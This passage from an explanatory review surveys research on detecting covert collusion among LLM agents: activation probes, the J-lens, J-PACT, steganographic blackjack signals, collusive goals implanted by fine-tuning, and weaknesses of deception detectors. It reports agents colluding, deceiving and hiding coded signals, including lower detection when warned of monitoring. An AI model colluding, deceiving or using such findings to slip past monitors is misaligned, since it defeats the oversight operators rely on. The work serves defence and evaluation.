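The researchers classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. According to Claude Sonnet 5, the agents put the coordination into words in only two of these when they justified or reflected on their verdicts. A monitor looking for an explicit agreement would therefore have found almost nothing. The probes did little better, as the best formula reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were at chance.

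These results are hard to interpret because an agent that approves work it can't check may just be careless. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many of the approvals were deliberate collusion. If many weren't, a good collusion probe should not have flagged those.

They also recreated part of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, with a message board where agents could ask for help. In 1,152 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, only four agents posted a solution, too few for a useful test. The probes also came from a different model, so the researchers had to cut its longer list of activations to fit.

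### Reading words from a model's activations

A probe's score does not show why a model's activations look suspicious. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that turns activations into words. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the matrix of rates of change it uses.

The method starts by calculating how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a matrix J for that layer. To read an activation list h, the researchers calculate

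word scores = W × norm(J × h),

where norm rescales the list and W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that h tends to make the model say at some point, even if it doesn't say them now.

For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top word at several layers. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and it silently chose soccer. When they replaced the "soccer" part of its activations with "rugby", it named rugby instead. The words the lens gives therefore correspond to something the model uses when it answers.

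Each token has its own direction in the activations, and the J-space consists of combinations of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space altogether, so a detector based on the J-space could miss collusion that has become routine. The lens also works with single tokens, so it may miss an idea that takes several tokens to express.

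### Concealment and remorse before a reply

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) applied the lens to NARCBench in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, and read each agent's activations just before it replied. They counted an agent as holding a concept if a related word was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of 20 middle layers.

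In the committee tasks, the internal states of 86 out of 100 colluders contained a concept related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When the researchers replaced the same agents' secret instructions with honest ones, the number fell to 33. An alarm based on these concepts would therefore catch 86% of colluders but wrongly flag a third of honest agents. Remorse, with words such as "regret" and "apologies", appeared in 51 of the colluders and only 3 of the honest versions.

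The gap might shrink in new scenarios, because Molinari and Bettineschi drew their word lists from words that were unusually common among these same colluders. Their list for misrepresentation also includes "wrong" and "bias", which an honest committee member might think of when examining weak evidence. The words may also partly reflect the instruction to deceive rather than a decision to follow it.

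The lens also detected the hidden signal in the blackjack games. At the end of the sender's message, lens readings of the receiver's internal states included words associated with the correct range of the count in 41% of hands with poor odds, 54% with neutral odds and 62% with good odds. For an honest agent reading the same table talk, words for any one range appeared in at most 10% of hands.

The researchers tested whether the receiver used these words by swapping its internal directions for "negative" and "hot", which stand for poor and good odds. They made the swap at every position except the last, where the model gives its answer. Without the swap, the receiver classified 2% of hands with poor odds as "hot". This rose to 30% after an exact swap and 57% after a swap a quarter stronger. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words at the higher strength never raised the figure above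 2%.

This is good evidence that the receiver's decoding depended on those concepts, but the edit mostly pushed its answers in one direction rather than simply reversing the code. After the exact exchange, the receiver still read 90% of hands with good odds as "hot", up from 81%.

### Finding a pair without examples

Trained probes need examples of collusion, and an operator may not have any for an unforeseen tactic. Molinari and Bettineschi's alternative, J-PACT, looks for pairs of agents whose activations share concepts more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group.

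The method breaks each agent's activations into J-space concepts and calculates each concept's share of the total. If concept c has share zᵢ in agent i and zⱼ in agent j, the overlap is √(zᵢzⱼ). The method then subtracts the average overlap between either agent and the others, and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose "benefactor" has a share of 0.09 in one member of the liver committee, 0.04 in another and 0.01 in each of the other two. The first two have an overlap of √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The first has an overlap of 0.03 with each of the other two agents, and the second has an overlap of 0.02 with each. These average 0.025, so the pair's score for this concept is 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035. If "liver" has the same share in all four agents, every pair scores zero for it. J-PACT averages each pair's scores over concepts, layers and rounds, and raises an alarm if the highest average passes a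 threshold.

Molinari and Bettineschi tested it on four models. To save computing time, they had each model read conversations that Rose and colleagues had published instead of producing its own. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Task | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other tasks, many with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

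With more observations, J-PACT's AUROC on committees rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. The other tasks provided only one observation per agent, and many of the agents had different jobs. Two honest reviewers have more in common with each other than with the programmer whose code they are reviewing, so J-PACT can't tell whether agents are similar because they share a role or a secret. The hospital's agents would present the same problem, since one reads patient files and another orders supplies.

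In a group of four, J-PACT also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the honest one. Each pair's outsiders are the members of the other pair, so both pairs have the same overlaps with outsiders. It can only divide the agents into two pairs for a person to investigate. When it detected collusion in the committee tasks, it divided them correctly 99% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

J-PACT can't be used on a group of agents that run on different models, because different models don't share a J-space. Trained probes could in principle work in such a group, with one probe for each model, but the probes' scores would need a common scale.

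### The missing test

Neither study tested undetectable steganography. The blackjack teams signalled through agreed types of remark, which changed how they talked. Once it had suitable examples, Claude Sonnet 5 classified all 40 games correctly from the text, which would be impossible with a perfectly secure code. The studies show that activations can reveal covert signals that many text monitors miss, but not whether they would reveal a signal that no text monitor could detect.

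A model that masks a payload with a key has to do extra computation, which might leave a stronger trace in its internal states. But if a program does the masking, the model might only have to copy out a sentence, which could leave a weaker trace.

Researchers could use the four greetings for a direct test. They would give an honest agent a random two-bit label and tell it to use the matching greeting. They would give a colluding agent a payload and a one-time key, and tell it to combine them silently and use the greeting that matches the result. Software would write the rest of the message, so that no other wording could give the colluder away. If the colluder did the arithmetic correctly, each greeting would appear a quarter of the time in both groups.

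The researchers would first confirm that text monitors did no better than chance. They would then apply probes trained on committees, without retraining them on greetings. The experiment would need three further groups:

- Agents that have a payload and a key but instructions not to use them, to find out whether the probe reacts merely to having the materials.
- Agents that pass the payload and key to a program, to measure how much evidence remains when the model doesn't do the encoding.
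- Honest agents whose greeting outside software replaces with a coded one. Probes should score 0.5 here, and any other result would point to a flaw in the experiment.

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 honest runs without a false alarm. They should also examine the receiver, which has to decode the message, because its internal states may reveal the collusion even if the sender's don't.

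### Access to every agent

HELIOS assumes that the operator can read the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues point out that this is realistic for a company running its own agents on open-weight models and for developers testing models before release. Companies that offer closed models over the internet can also run probes on them, but their customers usually can't.

If the hospital ran the records agent's model itself, it could inspect that agent's internal states, but it couldn't inspect those of a supplier's agent. It could still use a probe on its own agent, and an alarm from that agent alone might justify an investigation. However, it couldn't compare the two agents' internal states or check whether the supplier's agent was decoding a signal.

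Companies could share less than full access, because some of the HELIOS formulas need only one score per agent. Each company could run an agreed probe and report the score without disclosing activations. The hospital would then have to trust the supplier to run the probe honestly, and a supplier that benefits from a leak has an incentive not to. An independent auditor could run the probe instead if both companies gave it access.

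*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) treats lack of access to internal states as normal when agents belong to different organisations, and looks for a detector that works without that access. Such a detector does not need the supplier's cooperation, but if it relies only on what the agents write, the undetectability proofs apply to it.

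## What a detector's score on internal states proves

Suppose the hospital runs a probe on its purchasing agent, and one morning the agent's score is unusually high. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The agent has received an instruction to collude. A supplier may have hidden one in a catalogue, and the agent may have read it and refused.
- The agent holds the goal of favouring the supplier, which it got from an instruction or from training, but hasn't acted on it.
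- The agent has decided to inflate today's order.
- The outcome is already visible, because the inflated order has gone out and the agent's context contains a copy.

The hospital should respond differently in each case. If the agent refused a hidden instruction, the hospital could delete the instruction and keep the agent. If training gave the agent the goal, the hospital should replace the agent. If the agent has decided to inflate an order, the hospital needs to stop that order. If the order has already gone out, the hospital could have found it in its own order book without the detector.

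Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested which of these explanations accounts for the high scores in earlier studies. They found that the detectors mostly responded to the instruction.

### What differs between the groups

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. In the studies that Mohsin and Rahman examined, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. The table shows how the two groups differ in that comparison and in four alternatives.

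| Groups compared | Instruction | Goal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents, after the vote | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Colluders and honest agents, before the vote | Differs | Differs | Differs | None yet |
| Colluders and agents who refused the same instruction | Same | Differs | Differs | None yet |
| Agents who joined and agents who declined, given one prompt | Same | May differ | Differs | None yet |
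| Agents with and without a goal trained into their weights | None | Differs | Differs | None yet |

If a probe perfectly separates the groups in the first row, the operator learns only that the probe responds to at least one of the four differences between them. The other rows rule out some explanations, but no row isolates the decision. Mohsin and Rahman treat all agents that chose freely as having the same goal, but an agent that declined may never have held it. The groups in every row also write different messages, which affect their activations.

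### A benchmark with refusers

Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios of Rose and colleagues, in which a group chooses between two options and the evidence favours one. Groups of three to eight agents discussed the case in public for four rounds and then voted. In collusion episodes, some members received secret instructions to steer the group towards the option with less support from the evidence, without being noticed. Colluders with partners could also confer in private. In a second task, a review board decided whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

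According to the paper, the benchmark contains 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. The paper's breakdown of the committee episodes by type adds up to 4,300, so the 2,500 figure seems to leave out some types. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model.

In 300 committee episodes, agents received the colluders' instructions and private invitation word for word, plus a note saying that they had decided not to take part. Almost all of them followed the note, and 681 of their 706 private replies were refusals. Other episodes included agents who conferred privately for honest reasons, or who openly argued for the option that colluders would have pushed. The researchers tested their probes on scenarios and wordings that were not in the training data.

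### When the votes give the answer away

The benchmark counts collusion as successful if every colluder votes for the target option, so after the vote a detector can find successful collusion by looking at the result. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. Two language models that judged the transcripts scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it.

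Rose and colleagues also scored their committees after the vote, so the near-perfect results for those committees don't show that a probe could have warned anyone in time. The problem was smaller in code review, where honest boards also approved some changes. The vote rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 there, but caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore took their main measurements before the vote and counted every attempt, including the 588 of 1,000 committee attempts that failed. A defender wants to know about failed attempts too, because the same agents may succeed next time.

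### Agents who read the instruction and refused

The researchers trained a probe on their own data using the method of Rose and colleagues. It did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46), and only slightly better than chance at separating colluders from agents who had conferred for honest reasons (0.60).

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) introduces a second detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of the detection step. That version separated colluders from ordinary honest agents well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.568.

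| Type of agent | Share flagged by the AcMAS-style detector |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest agents who conferred privately | 76% |
| Honest agents without extra instructions | 19% |

This is less damaging if an operator only wants to know which agents have received a malicious instruction. The attacks in *When Agents Go Rogue* came from harmful instructions or injected messages, so detecting exposure helps defend against them. But AcMAS also corrects the activations of the agents it flags, so the operator doesn't have to remove them from the group. If it flags most refusers, it will alter the activations of agents that had already resisted the attack.

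The obvious remedy is to train a probe with refusers among the honest examples. Mohsin and Rahman trained their best probe this way, and it caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so the probe could have relied on that note rather than on anything the agents decided.

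The researchers removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from the context, and passed the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In code review it fell to 0.746, and on two larger models to 0.774 and 0.797, so the instructions accounted for most of the separation but not all. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe had not been trained on colluders' messages without their instructions.

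Another test avoids that problem. In some episodes the colluders received their instructions but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on their instructions. The score therefore depended partly on what the agents did, but agents that didn't act on their instructions still had a good chance of being flagged.

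Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found the same problem in single models. He told Google's Gemma 3 models to give false answers and trained probes to recognise the deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly anyway. The probes scored these examples just as high as real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more for both.

Mohsin and Rahman also ran a classifier that had no access to the model and used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542. An operator who tests a detector only against ordinary honest agents might therefore be using activations to measure something as simple as message length.

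### Why the text monitors did so badly

In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To find out how much a reader could learn from the public discussion, Mohsin and Rahman labelled each message with the option it supported and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of attempts and the best probe caught 86%. When no colluder had argued for the target, the classifier caught none and the probe caught 77%.

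This comparison supports the main claim for white-box inspection, since the probe detected attempts that left little evidence in public. But much of the probe's advantage came from the instruction, which was in the model's context and not in the public discussion. An operator who can record an agent's activations can usually also read its context, and should do that first. The probe is more useful when the instruction is hard to recognise. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompts and private messages caught only 49% of attempts.

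### Agents that chose for themselves

Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents the instructions and invitation with a note that they could choose whether to join. By a strict definition, 674 agents joined, meaning that they agreed in private and voted for the target, while 560 declined. A probe trained on these two groups can't separate them by their instructions, because both received the same ones.

On new scenarios, this decision probe distinguished agents that joined from those that declined with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from refusers in the main experiment with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data contained no refusal notes. With the instructions and private messages removed, its AUROC fell to 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

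The score of 0.73 is evidence that agents' decisions leave traces beyond the instruction. But both groups used the same weights, so once their private context was gone, only the public messages could make their activations differ. The probe must therefore have detected something in the public text. A perfectly secure code would leave no detectable trace in that text, so this result doesn't show that a probe could detect such a code.

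With the full context restored, the decision probe could work as a weak monitor. Its first version caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of several variants, which the researchers call exploratory, caught 45% at that rate and 24% at a rate of 0.1%. More examples of joining didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents who conferred honestly, which suggests that it responds more to private agreement than to an intention to deceive.

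Examples of a model's uninstructed choices may still make better training data for probes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it chose to tell when a scenario gave it an incentive. He scored probes by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and their accuracy on honest replies. A probe trained on the chosen lies scored 98% on the instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies scored at most 89% on the chosen ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained and tested on chosen lies.

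The gap was much wider when probes had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of the fabrications that the model chose itself. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the chosen lies.

### A goal without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model's weights so that agents would have it without being instructed to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies by colluders who had acted on their instructions, with those instructions removed from the context, and another copy on replies by agents who had conferred honestly. All the agents then received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, and the others never did.

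The best probe from the refuser experiments separated agents with the goal from the comparison agents with an AUROC of 0.995. The decision probe reached 0.928, and a reader of the agents' public positions reached 0.762, so the activations revealed more than those positions did. The best probe still reached 0.991 when the researchers kept only messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The probe can therefore detect collusion without an instruction, and an operator could use it to look for goals that a model picked up in training.

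The alarm threshold didn't carry over as well as the ranking. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main experiment, the best probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest fine-tuning and 28% of those on the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the groups with the implanted goal.

The test used one implanted version of the model and about 100 episodes in each condition. The probe might also have responded to the colluders' writing style, which the model could have learned from their replies along with the goal.

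Mohsin and Rahman suggest that their probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent hasn't refused. In one test, they removed the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, and successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% of attempts. Removing a random direction didn't reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. These results support a link with the goal, but they present their account as an interpretation they haven't tested directly.

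### Examples that nobody can label with confidence

All of these tests need examples of collusion that researchers can label correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. The paper gives three other explanations for behaviour that looks deceptive.

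A model can say something false without lying. It may be repeating a habit learned in training. A model that learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice needn't be trying to make Alice believe anything. It may also be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Gemini models told that they were Qwen, another company's model, were hard to persuade otherwise, so their claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

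The same doubts apply to agents told to steer a committee in secret, because these agents may treat the task as fiction. Mohsin and Rahman say their free-choice agents provide the unrequested decisions that other datasets lack. But those agents still received an instruction to collude, along with permission to ignore it.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient. For instance, researchers could label a reply deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. This works for many current models, but any model that deceives without writing down its plan would count as honest. Detectors trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can confirm this without examples of it.

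In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something and kept only replies in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also checked whether some of these beliefs affected the models' behaviour on other tasks. One model believed that its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate the user's words into French, it used feminine endings.

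The detectors scored worse with these better labels. The balanced accuracy of one established type of probe fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which asks the model whether it has just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the failure came from their thresholds.

A language model that read the subject's reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as part of an audit.

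They also reran a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The code that set the threshold contained an error, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a detector that responds to the right thing raises mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Let b be the share of episodes that are collusive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Then

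share of alarms that are real = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)].

Nobody knows how often agents collude, but suppose one episode in 1,000 is collusive. Among 100,000 episodes, 100 would be collusive and 99,900 honest. The best decision probe would catch 45 of the 100 and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms (45 of 1,044) would be correct.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
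|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 24% | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| 45% | 4% | 45 | 3,996 | 1.1% |

Perfect recall would only about double the share of alarms that are real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share more, but the probe then misses three-quarters of the collusion.

The last row shows what could happen if the threshold doesn't carry over to a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their best probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. An operator can reset the threshold using honest episodes from the new task, but has to be sure those episodes are honest.

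Colluders may also adapt to monitoring. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the detector's recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%. Kumar cites evidence that models can alter probe readings while continuing to deceive.

### What a second check has to do

The decision probe raises about 22 false alarms for every real one. For half of the confirmed alarms to be real, a second check has to be 22 times as likely to confirm a real alarm as a false one. For example, it could confirm 90% of the real alarms and 4% of the false ones, which would leave about 40 of each. For nine in ten confirmed alarms to be real, the check has to be about 200 times as likely to confirm a real alarm as a false one.

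These rates have to hold for episodes that the probe has already flagged, so the second check needs different evidence from the probe's. If the false alarms were all refusers, adding the AcMAS-style detector would barely help, because it flags 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, a ratio of 1.04. A monitor that reads the text would do no better against an undetectable message.

The hospital could instead check what the agent did. A person could compare a flagged order with admissions, prescriptions and remaining stock before the order goes out. At ten minutes each, 1,044 checks would take 174 hours. If a program could make the same comparison cheaply, the hospital should run it on every order, and would then have less need for the probe.

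The probe is most useful when the second check takes too long to run on every episode. Checking all 100,000 episodes by hand would take about 16,700 hours. With only 174 hours available, the hospital would find about one collusive episode by checking at random, but up to 45 by checking the episodes the probe flagged.
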